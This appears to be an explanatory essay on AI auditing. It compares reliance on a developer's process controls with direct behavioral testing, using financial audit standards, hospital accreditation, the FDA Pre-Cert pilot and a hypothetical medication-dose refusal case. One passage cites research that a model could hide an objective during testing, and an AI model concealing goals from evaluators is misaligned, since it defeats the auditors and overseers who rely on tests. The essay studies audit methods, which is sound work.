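# Relying on development-process controls versus directly testing AI system behavior

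## The two things an AI auditor can examine

In an audit, an independent examiner judges something against stated criteria for people who cannot check it themselves. In a financial audit, the most familiar kind, an outside accountant examines a company's books and gives an opinion that investors and lenders rely on. AI auditors do comparable work on AI systems and the companies that develop them. They can examine how the developer works, including what data it used, how it trained the model, which tests it ran and who approved the release. They can also test what the finished system does. Testing is expensive and its results soon go out of date, so it matters whether auditors may test less when they find the developer's work in good order.

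### Audits and assurance

The word "audit" comes from the Latin *auditus*, a hearing. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) traces the modern financial audit to shareholders' need to hold the professional managers of large industrial companies to account. Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 required directors to give investors audited accounts.

Accountants now use a more general definition that covers much besides accounts. It comes from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the International Standards on Auditing. Under the framework in the IAASB's *Supplement to the Handbook of International Quality Control, Auditing, Review, Other Assurance* (2022), which the IAASB kept in its handbook (2025), an "assurance engagement" has three parties. A practitioner (the auditor) gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion about a subject. A responsible party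 answers for that subject. Intended users, who must include someone other than the responsible party, rely on the conclusion. For an AI system, the responsible party is usually the developer, and the users might be a hospital considering buying the system, an insurer, a regulator or the public.

The auditor also needs criteria, the benchmarks for judging the subject. The IAASB requires them to be relevant, complete, neutral, understandable, and reliable enough that different practitioners would measure the same thing similarly. A vague expectation such as "the assistant is safe around medicines" does not qualify, because two honest auditors could look at the same answers and disagree. A maximum rate for a defined error on a defined kind of request could qualify.

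*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for audits of the companies that build the most capable systems, gives two reasons why users can't check for themselves: many of the details that matter are legitimately confidential, and interpreting them takes expertise. The developer could report on itself, but it has a commercial interest in releasing the product. It may also have auditors on its own staff. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) observes that outsiders tend not to regard such internal audits as independent, and that the results seldom leave the company.

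"Assurance" is the confidence that an audit gives its users, and it has two levels. For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a direct opinion that the claim is fairly stated. For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk of being wrong, and concludes only that nothing has come to light to suggest the claim is materially false. ("Material" errors are those that could reasonably change what users decide.) Reasonable assurance still falls short of certainty, because auditors test samples and much of their evidence is persuasive but not conclusive. The IAASB doesn't define "acceptably low" as a percentage but leaves it to professional judgment, which is harder to rely on in a new field, where auditors have less experience of what usually goes wrong.

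Brundage and colleagues adapt the idea into four levels for AI. The lowest, which they also call limited assurance, typically takes a few weeks, and their sample conclusion for it is cautious: in three weeks of testing, the auditors found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The sample conclusion for the next level covers both the system and the company. The auditors reproduced the developer's own capability tests, and they confirmed that the company had followed its release gate, a rule against releasing a model until it has passed stated tests or reviews.

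### How a model gets its behavior

A language model learns its behavior from data instead of having programmers write it out line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of general-purpose AI, describes the stages of this process. The developer first collects text and other material and filters it, for instance to remove duplicates or dangerous content. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and after each error an algorithm slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. Fine-tuning continues the training on smaller, chosen sets of examples, such as requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards outputs it wants and penalizes those it does not. Developers usually alternate between these later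 stages and their own tests until they are satisfied with the results.

Users usually interact with a model as part of a system, which also includes the developer's standing instructions (a "system prompt"), filters that block certain inputs or outputs, and perhaps tools such as web search. ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-5 was one of the models inside it. The distinction matters to an auditor because a developer can change the system without retraining the model. Brundage and colleagues point out that a new tool or a looser filter setting can change the risk significantly while the model stays the same, so even a careful finding from last month may no longer describe the current product.

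### Process evidence and behavioral testing

Process evidence is evidence about how a developer built, governed and checked a system. Much of it concerns controls. A control is a step that an organization takes to prevent a failure, or to find and correct one. (The research program known as "AI control" is something else.) Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, list the records an auditor might ask for at each stage of development, and for each record they suggest a check:

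- Filtering logs show which rules the developer applied to its training data and how much it removed. The auditor confirms that the filter caught known categories of harmful content.
- The minutes of a risk committee show what its members discussed. The auditor looks for any release that went ahead despite a documented and unresolved safety concern.
- Change logs for the training code show who altered what. The auditor looks for changes that nobody authorized or explained.

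In each case the auditor checks more than whether a document exists. A policy can be well designed but widely ignored, so Gomez and colleagues have auditors assess both the design of a control and how it works in practice.

Behavioral testing means giving the system inputs and judging its outputs against a criterion. The auditor might send a fixed set of prompts and count the bad answers, or have skilled people search for prompts that produce them, which is known as red-teaming. Another method borrows from social science, where researchers have sent employers near-identical résumés under different names to detect discrimination. Mökander places a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru in this tradition. Without needing any internal documents, they ran photographs of faces through commercial gender classifiers and found the classifiers markedly more accurate on lighter-skinned men than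 on darker-skinned women.

Testing has a large practical advantage because auditors can often do it without the developer's permission, whereas they depend on the developer for nearly all process evidence. Process evidence is better for explaining causes, however. A test can reveal that a system treats two groups differently, but the cause may be an unrepresentative dataset or a skipped validation step, which an auditor finds by examining how the developer worked.

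Some evidence falls between the two. If a developer hands over a report on its own red-teaming exercise, the report is about behavior, but the auditor has seen only a record of how the developer checked that behavior. For the auditor, the report is therefore process evidence, at least until the auditor reruns some of the tests. Under the IAASB's general guidance on reliability, evidence that auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence they obtain by inference or inquiry. Under the same guidance, evidence that a company generates internally is more reliable when the related controls are effective, so an auditor has a reason to care about the developer's controls even when mainly interested in its test results.

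The IAASB's framework also treats an organization's processes as a subject of assurance, separate from the results they produce. An auditor could correctly conclude that a safety committee met and voted as its rules require, and still have no view on how the model answers questions.

### Reducing tests or directing them

The question is whether an auditor with good process evidence may do less behavioral testing, or may only use that evidence to decide where to test. Financial auditors may, within limits, check a company's accounts less thoroughly when they have tested its controls and found them effective, which is called controls reliance. AI auditors have an obvious reason to want the same permission. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very loosely, that an audit at their lowest level would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and one at the next level $1 million or more. Gomez and colleagues rate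 audits of the model itself as the most expensive kind and the quickest to lose their value, because new ways of attacking and prompting models keep appearing. They rate governance audits as cheaper and longer-lasting. Gomez and colleagues also cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so any saving on tests would recur several times a year.

Mökander describes audits of the technology and audits of the developer's processes as complementary, and wants input-output testing to form part of broader procedures. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether good controls justify less testing, since people who would cut testing on those grounds and people who would never allow it could both agree that the two kinds of audit belong together. Other writers favor audits centered on either process or outcomes. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on AI tools for lawyers,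 argues that many organizations lack good evidence about how well the tools perform and have substituted policies and procedures, which cannot fill the gap. This is an objection to replacing measurement with process, and it doesn't directly address whether process evidence could justify a smaller measurement.

Behavioral testing also has limits. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that no amount of it can establish that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during the test leaves the same record as a model that never had one. They accept behavioral evidence as sufficient for more bounded claims, such as a limit on bias or proof that a capability is present. A study of how many tests process evidence might save should therefore start with a claim about the rate of a visible error rather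 than one about hidden objectives, which tests could not settle anyway.

### The medication-dose case

A hypothetical developer offers a general-purpose assistant. Its policy says the assistant should not tell people what dose of a medicine to take, because it cannot examine them or see their records. The developer publicly claims that the assistant gives an individual dose in fewer than 1 in 100 requests where a user describes a particular person and asks how much of a named medicine that person should take. An answer counts as a failure if it states an amount for that person, whether or not the amount is medically correct. Quoting the general instructions on the packet or sending the user to a pharmacist does not count as a failure.

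The claim concerns requests that ordinary users send to the released assistant. This scope has to be fixed in advance because a system could easily fail on fewer than 1 in 100 everyday questions but far more often on questions worded to get round a refusal.

The developer has four controls in place.

| Control | What the developer does | Records an auditor could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Data filter | Removes documents that match patients' details to doses before pretraining | Filter rules, logs of removed documents, samples of what remained |
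| Refusal training | Fine-tunes the model on dose requests paired with refusals, then rewards refusals in reinforcement learning | Training examples, instructions to the people who rated answers, change logs |
| Safety committee | Reviews the evidence and signs off each release | Minutes, recorded objections, signed approvals |
| Internal test suite | Runs a set of dose requests on each new model, which must pass before release | Test requests, scores, the exact version tested |

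Such layering is common. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers using a strategy called defence-in-depth, in which they combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in later monitoring so that the failure of any one does less damage.

To judge the claim with a behavioral test, an auditor would send the released assistant a sample of dose requests like those its users send, count the answers that give an individual dose, and compare the rate with 1 in 100. Before doing so, the auditor reviews the records and finds them in good order. The filter removed what its rules said it should, the refusal examples are sensible, the committee's minutes show real argument, and the version that passed the internal suite is the version on sale.

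If the auditor may use process evidence to reduce testing, they can send fewer requests than if the records were poor or missing. If they may use it only to direct testing, they send just as many requests but use the records to choose some of them. These might be in a language that the refusal examples left out, or about medicines missing from the filter's word list.

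## Why financial auditors may rely on internal controls

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the conditions under which auditors of listed companies may rely on internal controls, and it inspects the audit firms. Most of the relevant requirements are in three of its standards. *AS 1101* defines the risks that an auditor must keep low, *AS 2301* covers the testing done in response to those risks, and *AS 2315* covers sampling.

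The PCAOB amended AS 2301 to address software that analyzes electronic records, and the amended version applies to financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. Only one paragraph of AS 2315, about risks other than sampling, changes on December 15, 2026.

### The audit risk formula

Audit risk is the chance that an auditor approves accounts that are materially wrong. AS 1101 divides it into three parts:

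- Inherent risk is the risk of a material error before the auditor considers any controls. It is higher for a difficult estimate than for a bank balance.
- Control risk is the risk that the company's controls neither prevent a material error nor find it in time.
- Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's own procedures miss a material error that exists.

Inherent risk and control risk belong to the company, so the auditor can only assess them, but detection risk depends on the auditor's work. If the company looks riskier, the auditor has to lower detection risk by doing more substantive testing, which means checking the accounts directly. This testing comes in two forms. In tests of details, the auditor examines individual items, such as the date and amount of a sale. In analytical procedures, the auditor checks whether totals make sense, for instance by comparing a year's interest payments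 with the size of the loan.

An appendix to AS 2315 puts the relationship into a formula for planning:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

- AR is the audit risk that the auditor will accept. More exactly, it is the chance that an error as large as the "tolerable misstatement" remains undetected after all the work. The tolerable misstatement is the largest error in one account that would still leave the accounts as a whole free of material error.
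- IR is inherent risk.
- CR is control risk. An auditor who thinks that the controls would stop such an error about half the time sets CR at 50%.
- AP is the chance that analytical procedures, and any other substantive tests apart from the planned test of details, miss an error that got past the controls.
- TD is the chance that the test of details misses an error that got past everything else.

AP and TD together make up detection risk. To plan a test of details, the auditor chooses AR, estimates IR, CR and AP, and solves for the remaining term: TD = AR / (IR × CR × AP).

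The PCAOB's worked figures use an acceptable audit risk of 5% and an inherent risk of 100%. If the auditor performs no other substantive tests, AP is also 100%. With no reliance on controls, CR is 100% and TD is 0.05 / (1 × 1 × 1), or 5%. If the controls would stop half of such errors, CR is 50% and TD is 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 1), or 10%. The auditor can then accept twice the risk of being misled by the sample, so a smaller sample is enough, although the sample size does not fall by half.

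The PCAOB gives the allowable TD for a range of cases, dropping fractions of a percent:

| Control risk (CR) | AP = 10% | AP = 30% | AP = 50% | AP = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | may need no test | may need no test | may need no test | 50% |
| 30% | may need no test | 55% | 33% | 16% |
| 50% | may need no test | 33% | 20% | 10% |
| 100% | 50% | 16% | 10% | 5% |

The auditor may need no test of details when the controls and the other tests have already reduced the risk to 5% or less. The lowest control risk in the table is 10% because the PCAOB assumes that no control is completely effective. The PCAOB offers the formula as an aid that some auditors find useful and warns that the formula leaves out some factors.

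### How an auditor tests a control

Under AS 2301, auditors may set control risk below the maximum only if they have evidence that particular controls were well designed and worked throughout the period of reliance. An impression that the company is well run isn't enough. Auditors may also choose not to seek evidence about controls, leave control risk at the maximum, and test the accounts more heavily.

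A company that pays thousands of supplier invoices a year might require a clerk to match each invoice to an order and a delivery record, then sign it off before payment. The auditor first asks whether this check would stop the errors that matter if someone with the authority and skill to do it did it properly. It should stop payment for goods that never arrived, but it would not catch an invoice that was never entered. To judge the design, the auditor questions staff, watches them work and reads documents, usually while following a transaction through the company's process in what is called a walkthrough.

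Next, the auditor finds out whether the clerk really does the check. The PCAOB ranks four ways of doing this, from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

1. Inquiry: the auditor asks the clerk.
2. Observation: the auditor watches the clerk match some invoices.
3. Inspection: the auditor looks through the signed records.
4. Re-performance: the auditor takes the same invoices, orders and delivery records and matches them again.

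Inquiry alone is never enough to show that a control works. Observation covers only the time when the auditor is present, and a signature doesn't prove that the signer checked the work. The auditor can learn whether the clerk reached the right answer by re-performing the control.

The evidence must also cover the period for which the auditor relies on the control. An auditor who tests a control in September has to decide what more evidence to collect for the rest of the year. If the company has changed the control significantly since the test, the auditor needs evidence about the new version. Results from earlier audits can reduce this year's work on a control, but the auditor still needs some current evidence for every control they rely on.

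AS 2315 gives an example of sample size in which the auditor will tolerate a deviation rate of 5%, a deviation being an occasion when staff did not carry out the control as prescribed. If the auditor examines 60 items and finds no deviations, the auditor may conclude that there is an acceptably low risk that the true rate is above 5%. If the true rate were exactly 5%, the chance of finding no deviations in 60 items would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%.

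Two deviations in a sample of 60 is a rate of only 3.3%, but that result would be too weak as evidence that the true rate is below 5%. If the true rate were 5%, an auditor would still see two or fewer deviations about 42% of the time. Missing paperwork doesn't help the company, because the auditor ordinarily counts an item that they cannot check as a deviation.

When a control fails its test, the auditor can look for another control that addresses the same risk. Otherwise the auditor assesses control risk as higher and does more substantive testing.

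### Where reliance stops

AS 2301 requires auditors to do some substantive testing for every relevant assertion about every significant account, however low the control risk. (An assertion is a specific claim implicit in the accounts, such as that the recorded inventory exists.) Analytical procedures count as substantive testing, so the cells in the table that call for no test of details are consistent with this requirement. For "significant risks", which include all risks of fraud, the auditor must perform tests of details aimed at the particular risk.

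Fraud gets this treatment partly because managers can override controls. The clerk's matching does not protect against a finance director who orders the clerk to sign or makes a false entry in the ledger. Auditors therefore examine ledger entries for signs of fraud, review estimates for bias and ask whether unusual transactions had a real business purpose. They also vary their tests from year to year and perform some without notice, which makes it harder for the company to prepare.

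Two further rules separate evidence about controls from evidence about results. An auditor may not infer that a control works from the absence of errors in the accounts, since the clerk might have skipped every check in a year when the suppliers made no mistakes. A deviation from a control also doesn't always lead to an error. A payment without an approval signature may still be proper and correctly recorded, and the PCAOB expects misstatements to occur at a lower rate than deviations.

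An auditor therefore cannot calculate control risk (CR) from the deviation rate alone. CR is the chance that the controls let a large error through, and it depends on what the matching can catch as well as how often the clerk does it. A sample of 60 perfect sign-offs can support a CR of 50% or 30%, and the auditor has to use judgment to choose the number.

Auditors may also use what they know about a company to pick out suspicious items for testing, but they can't treat those items as representative of the rest. The PCAOB's recent amendments require an auditor who selects specific items to consider whether the unselected ones could contain a material error, and to test further if there is a reasonable possibility that they do. Similarly, in the medication-dose case, requests in a language that the refusal training left out could expose a serious fault, but they wouldn't give the auditor the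 failure rate across ordinary users.

### When auditors have to test controls

Auditors must sometimes test controls because no amount of substantive testing would be enough by itself. AS 2301 gives the example of information that exists only in electronic form. Suppose an online retailer's software takes each order, records the sale and updates the stock. An auditor could compare thousands of these records and find that they all agree, even if someone had altered the software to drop certain sales before recording them. The auditor therefore needs evidence about who can change the software and the data.

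The PCAOB makes the same point about accounting estimates that come from complex models. A bank's estimate of future loan losses is one example. The auditor cannot check it against an invoice or against actual losses, which have not happened yet, so confidence in the estimate depends partly on how the bank built and checked its model.

The accounting rule that auditors of bank models must look at controls doesn't imply that auditors of language models should mainly do the same, even though language models are also complex. The rule adds tests of controls to the substantive tests without replacing them, and the PCAOB asks for more persuasive evidence about controls when an audit consists mainly of testing them. An auditor can also observe an assistant's behavior today by asking it about a dose and reading the answer, whereas next year's loan losses can't be observed yet.

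### Why reliance suits accounting

Relying on controls is reasonable in the invoice example, and in much of accounting, because the clerk makes the same check on thousands of similar invoices. If the auditor tests 60 drawn from the whole year, the results are good evidence about the rest. Automated checks are often better still. The PCAOB generally treats them as less risky than checks by an individual if the company has effective controls over the software.

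The company and the auditor also agree on what counts as correct before anyone looks at the results. Accounting rules determine whether a payment belongs in this year's expenses, and under what heading. Re-performance is possible only because the clerk and the auditor can apply the same rules to the same invoice.

The control also acts directly on the item that would cause an error in the accounts. When the clerk rejects a false invoice, it does not reach the accounts. The auditor can trace the path from the check to the ledger and see what the check prevented.

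The PCAOB mostly limits reliance on controls where these features are weak. Unusual transactions differ from the thousands that pass through the routine check. Estimates leave room for judgment about what is correct, and when a manager overrides a control, the transaction bypasses it. An AI auditor could check each of the developer's controls for the same features. In the medication-dose case, the developer has defined a failure in advance, as accountants would want. However, its refusal training took place before release, so it does not screen each answer the way the clerk inspects each invoice.

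### The objection to multiplying the risks

Researchers have criticized the formula since the 1980s. The most common complaint is that multiplying the risks implies they are independent. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 2* (2000), many critics believe the risks are dependent, and that an auditor who ignores this may get a biased estimate of audit risk.

Suppose a company's controls miss half of all large errors and the auditor's tests also miss half. If the misses are unrelated, a quarter of the errors get past both. If the auditor's tests miss exactly the errors that the controls miss, half get past both, and the tests catch nothing that the controls missed. Some overlap is likely in practice, since an employee who hides a theft from the clerk will probably try to hide it from the auditor too. An AI developer could create the same overlap by using one list of medicines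 to build both its data filter and its test suite.

Multiplying the risks is still valid if each one is conditional on those before it. The Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 1* (2000) likewise warns that the model works only when auditors consider the components in relation to each other. The PCAOB's definitions partly reflect this, because AP and TD are the chances of missing an error that escaped the earlier checks. But the same appendix calls the components "independent risks", and an auditor who estimates each one separately could easily forget the condition.

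Leslie (1984), in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*, raised a different problem. Leslie, who worked at the Canadian accounting firm Clarkson Gordon, pointed out that the formula gives the chance, before the audit begins, that an error exists and everybody misses it. Once the audit has found nothing, the auditor needs to know how likely it is that an error exists given that nobody found one. In the PCAOB's symbols, that is:

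Remaining risk = (IR × CR × AP × TD) / [(IR × CR × AP × TD) + (1 − IR)]

The denominator adds the probabilities of the two ways an audit can come out clean: there was an error and every check missed it, or there was no error. Leslie's example has an inherent risk of 75%, a control risk of 30%, an AP of 40% and a TD of 25%. The ordinary formula puts the risk at 2.25%, and the conditional one puts it at about 8.3%. To bring the conditional figure down to 3%, the auditor would need a TD of about 8.6%, compared with 33% under the ordinary formula. The lower TD requires a sample more than twice as large.

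This matters more when an error was more likely to begin with. At an inherent risk of 50%, Leslie's method gives almost the same allowances as the PCAOB's table. At 75%, with control risk at 50% and no other tests, the sample should be about 45% larger than the table implies. The table assumes an inherent risk of 100%, which makes sense only as a refusal to give the company any credit. Taken literally, it would mean that an error certainly exists, so any audit that found none would have missed it.

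Leslie was also answering Cushing and Loebbecke, whose 1983 critique of the formula is among the best known. They had said the simple product was equivalent to a model in a study by Canada's institute of accountants. Leslie replied that the study group had recommended the conditional version.

These objections are good reasons to distrust the exact percentages, but weaker reasons to reject reliance on controls. In Leslie's version too, halving control risk doubles the allowable TD, as long as the other risks are conditional and stay the same. The independence objection is a more serious challenge to relying on controls, because an auditor whose tests miss the same errors as the controls may greatly underestimate the risk.

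### Whether auditors really test less

Auditors may test less when they rely on internal controls, but there is surprisingly little evidence that they do. O'Keefe, Simunic and Stein (1994) studied the hours that one large firm spent on its audits. Hogan and Wilkins (2008) report in *Evidence on the Audit Risk Model* that the study found that hours varied with a client's size, complexity and inherent risk, but found no link with reliance on controls.

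Bell, Knechel and Willingham (1994), in *An Exploratory Analysis of the Determinants of Audit Engagement Resource Allocations*, reanalyzed the same data, which covered 249 clients between 1986 and 1989. They predicted the hours for each audit from the client's size. Auditors had relied on controls to a moderate or extensive degree in 9% of the audits that took less time than predicted and 10% of those that took more. Inherent risk, by contrast, was low in 43% of the first group and 25% of the second.

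These figures are weaker evidence against relying on controls than they appear. Only about one audit in ten relied much on controls, so a statistical test had little reliance to detect. Total hours are also an imprecise measure, because testing controls takes time too. An auditor could halve the tests of invoices and spend the saved hours testing the clerk's controls, without changing the total.

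Mock and Wright (1999), in *Are audit program plans risk-adjusted?*, avoided the second problem by looking at the planned tests themselves. They used the working papers for 74 randomly selected manufacturing clients to compare auditors' risk assessments with their plans for testing receivables, the money that customers owed. A few risks were associated with the plans, but the overall relationship was not strong. The plans changed little from year to year, and auditors used many of the same tests on very different clients, so they seem to have relied more on habit than on the formula.

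There is some evidence that auditors respond to bad controls. Hogan and Wilkins compared 284 companies that disclosed control deficiencies in 2003 and 2004 with 6,451 others in the same industries, using audit fees from the year before the disclosure, when the problems probably already existed. After allowing for size, inherent risk and other factors, they found that the companies with deficiencies had paid about 35% more, and that fees were higher when the problems were more severe. The higher fees may have paid for extra testing, although Hogan and Wilkins could not rule out that auditors were simply charging more for a risky client. Even if the fees did pay for extra testing, the study doesn't show how much less testing auditors do when controls are good.

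External auditors can also rely on the company's internal auditors. *The Effect of an Internal Audit Function on Audit Effort*, which uses working papers from one of the four largest accounting firms, reports that greater reliance on internal auditors led external auditors to do more of their work during the year and less at the end. It did not significantly change the amount or kind of work they did.

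Auditors can also rely on controls too readily. The PCAOB's *Observations from 2010 Inspections of Domestic Annually Inspected Firms* (2012) covers 309 audits by eight firms. In 46 of them, the firm had too little evidence for its opinion on the company's controls, and in 39 of those 46 it also had too little for its opinion on the accounts. According to the PCAOB, the two problems were connected because firms had generally planned their substantive tests around controls that they had not tested well enough to rely on.

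*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that the share of inspected audits with insufficient evidence at the four largest firms fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. A finding of insufficient evidence rarely means that the accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, counts one restatement among the 312 audits that the PCAOB reviewed in 2025.

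Some observers doubt that audits improved so quickly. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17%. It suggests that the regulator may have softened after the government replaced most of its board and cut its budget, but acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process. The headline rate is also a poor measure of controls reliance because it combines failures to test controls with failures to test the accounts. At KPMG, inspectors found eight deficient audits out of 64. The PCAOB (2026) attributed the problems mainly to one or both kinds of testing, but did not say how often the firm had reduced its testing of the accounts by relying on controls it had not properly checked.

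## Whether sound processes have predicted sound results in other industries

Relying on process controls makes sense only if organizations with good processes also tend to get good results. Financial regulators, hospital inspectors, environmental agencies and the US medical device regulator have all acted on that belief, and researchers have studied how accurate it was.

A correlation between process and results could have several explanations. Good processes may cause good results. Or rich and competent organizations may have both, in which case a certificate helps to identify good firms even if the process achieves nothing. An auditor could use the certificate this way only until weaker firms adopted the process to earn the credit. The certificate may also measure paperwork and be a poor guide to how the organization really works.

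### Companies that restated their accounts

Since November 2004, Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required companies listed in the United States to report on whether their internal controls over financial reporting are effective. A company that discovers a material error in its published accounts must restate them. If the reports on controls were informative, many companies that restated should have reported weak controls beforehand.

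Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had to restate their accounts because of errors stemming from weak controls. Only a minority had disclosed the weaknesses while their accounts were wrong, and that share fell over time. Companies that needed to raise outside capital were less likely to disclose, perhaps because an admission would have harmed them more.

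A later study by Rice, Weber and Wu covered 659 companies that restated their financial statements between November 2004 and 2010. According to the American Accounting Association, only 134 of them, or 20%, had reported a material weakness in their controls before the restatement. Of the other 525 companies, 314 acknowledged when they restated that their controls had been weak.

These figures limit how reassuring a clean report can be. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 companies will have to restate. About 80 of them will have reported no weakness. Even if all 900 sound companies also report no weakness, about 80 of the 980 companies with clean reports will restate, or about 8%. A clean report therefore lowers the risk only from 10% to 8%, and it would lower it less if some sound companies reported weaknesses.

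A bad report can be much more informative. If 5% of the sound companies report a weakness, then 45 sound companies and 20 that will restate have bad reports, so the risk of restatement for a company with a bad report is 20 in 65, or about 31%.

Weak controls and wrong accounts often occurred together in this sample, as they would if controls prevent errors. Hindsight may exaggerate the link, since a company that has just found an error has good reason to look for a weakness that explains it. The companies' reports on their controls were unreliable. An auditor who re-performs a control should learn more than these reports disclose, but the restatements are a reason not to accept a company's own conclusion about its controls.

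### Accredited hospitals

American hospitals usually need to pass an inspection before they can treat patients on Medicare, the public insurance program for older people. Private accrediting organizations, the largest of which is the Joint Commission, inspect most hospitals, and state agencies inspect the rest.

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had reviewed, using records of about 4.2 million Medicare patients. Among patients with 15 common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days of admission to an accredited hospital and 10.6% after admission to a state-reviewed one. The difference did not meet the study's preset threshold for statistical significance. Readmission rates for these conditions were slightly lower at accredited hospitals, at 22.4%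 against 23.2%. The death rate after six common types of surgery was 2.4% in both groups. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by other organizations.

Medical patients at accredited hospitals were about 4% less likely to die, a difference too small to justify an auditor cutting testing in half. Hospital wealth may explain some of that difference. Advisory Board (2018) quotes Ashish Jha, a co-author of the study, as observing that large, wealthy hospitals are more likely to have Joint Commission accreditation. However, the study compared two kinds of inspection, so it cannot show that inspection is useless.

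Pellegrini (2019) defended accreditation in a reply to Lam and colleagues, saying that 135 of 170 published articles with a statistical analysis favored accreditation or certification. He also argued that researchers should measure the outcomes that accreditation is meant to improve. This is a fair point, but a count of favorable articles doesn't show how large the benefits were or whether better hospitals were more likely to seek accreditation. Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues (2011), most of whom worked for the Joint Commission, found in *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* that accredited hospitals did better on measures of whether staff gave recommended care. Those are measures of process, so one would expect accreditation to affect them more than it affects deaths.

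*The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, identified 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen found benefits, five found none, and no study found harm overall. Some of the better results came from comparing hospitals by how fully they complied with the standards instead of by whether they held a certificate. Mortality was lower at hospitals with high compliance than at those with low compliance. This suggests that a pass-or-fail certificate omits useful information, although good management may again explain both the high compliance and the low mortality.

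Researchers can partly deal with that problem by following the same hospitals over time. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* covers 962 public hospitals, 542 of them accredited by 2017. Mortality at the accredited hospitals was about an eighth lower after accreditation than before, but the study also followed the hospitals without accreditation and concluded that accreditation had not improved quality.

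*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during inspection weeks with patients admitted in the three weeks before and after. About 7.0% of those admitted during an inspection died within 30 days, against 7.2% of the others. Differences in wealth between hospitals cannot explain the gap, because each hospital was compared with itself. Staff probably saved lives by doing something differently while inspectors were present, which is evidence that process can cause results. But they seem to have stopped afterwards, so the inspectors saw slightly better care than usual.

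### Rules that make firms plan for their own risks

Regulators sometimes require a firm to study its own risks and write a plan to reduce them, without telling it what equipment to use or what result to reach. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, call this a management-based approach. One example they give is Responsible Care, a program run by the US chemical industry's trade association. It requires managers to assess the risk of accidents, write an emergency plan, train employees and inform the surrounding community, but it sets no safety level for plants to meet.

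To certify an organization under the international standards ISO 9001 (quality management), ISO 14001 (environmental management) or the newer ISO/IEC 42001 (AI management), a certifying body checks that it has procedures for setting goals, monitoring its work and correcting problems. ISO 9001 sets no maximum defect rate and ISO 14001 sets no limit on emissions, so two factories certified under ISO 14001 can pollute at very different rates. Firms also choose whether to apply, so if certified firms perform better, the reason may be that better firms were more willing to apply.

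Laws are easier to evaluate than voluntary programs because firms don't choose whether to take part. In the 1990s, 14 US states adopted management-based rules for toxic chemicals. Data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without such rules indicate that the rules measurably improved plants' environmental performance. This is some of the best evidence that required planning can improve results, although the adopting states may have differed from the others in ways that also affected pollution.

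However, the plants reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* found that when states adopted programs that made pollution easier to monitor, reported releases could go up or down, depending on how well regulators could verify the reports. A plant might report less pollution without producing less if it expects nobody to check, or it might start counting properly because it expects a check, and so appear to pollute more.

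Researchers could detect the benefit of the state rules only because the plants kept reporting their releases. The rules therefore also don't show that a regulator could read a plant's plan and stop measuring its emissions.

### The FDA's precertification pilot

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came closest to doing what AI auditors are considering, which is accepting evidence about a developer's processes in place of evidence about its products. The FDA regulates software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device, and manufacturers of many devices must submit evidence before selling them. This system was built for hardware and suits software poorly, because companies update software every few weeks or months. In July 2017, the agency began a pilot called Pre-Cert, under which it would appraise a company and then give that company's products a lighter review or none.

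The FDA's *Software Precertification Program* (2019) describes how the agency would look for excellence in a company in five areas: product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a proactive culture. The agency broke these down into elements in 12 domains, such as risk management, change control and testing. A company would explain how its practices satisfied each element and supply performance indicators it chose itself, with targets and trends. It could also offer existing certificates, including ISO 9001, as evidence.

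This gave companies a lot of freedom to decide what counted as excellence. In one of the agency's examples, a company shows that it learns from users by tracking how quickly it brings changes to market and whether comments about new features are mostly positive. These measures can indicate whether customers like an app, but an app can do well on both and still miss a diagnosis.

The agency planned two levels of precertification. Level 1 would let companies that demonstrated excellence but had a limited track record sell certain lower-risk software without review. Level 2 would require a proven record and extend the exemption to some moderate-risk software. A new product that diagnosed or treated a critical condition would always need a streamlined review. That review would omit many documents about how the company developed software, since the appraisal had covered them, but it would still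 include the product's clinical performance, cybersecurity and hazards. The appraisal would therefore have replaced direct examination only for products that skipped review, while for riskier products it would mostly have replaced other process evidence.

In the first test, in 2019, FDA reviewers reassessed products the agency had already reviewed, using a streamlined package and a summary of a company appraisal. They generally said they could reach a decision. But the summary was a mock-up that staff had written from public comments and visits to pilot companies. The exercise showed that reviewers could work with such a document, but not whether a good appraisal predicted a good product.

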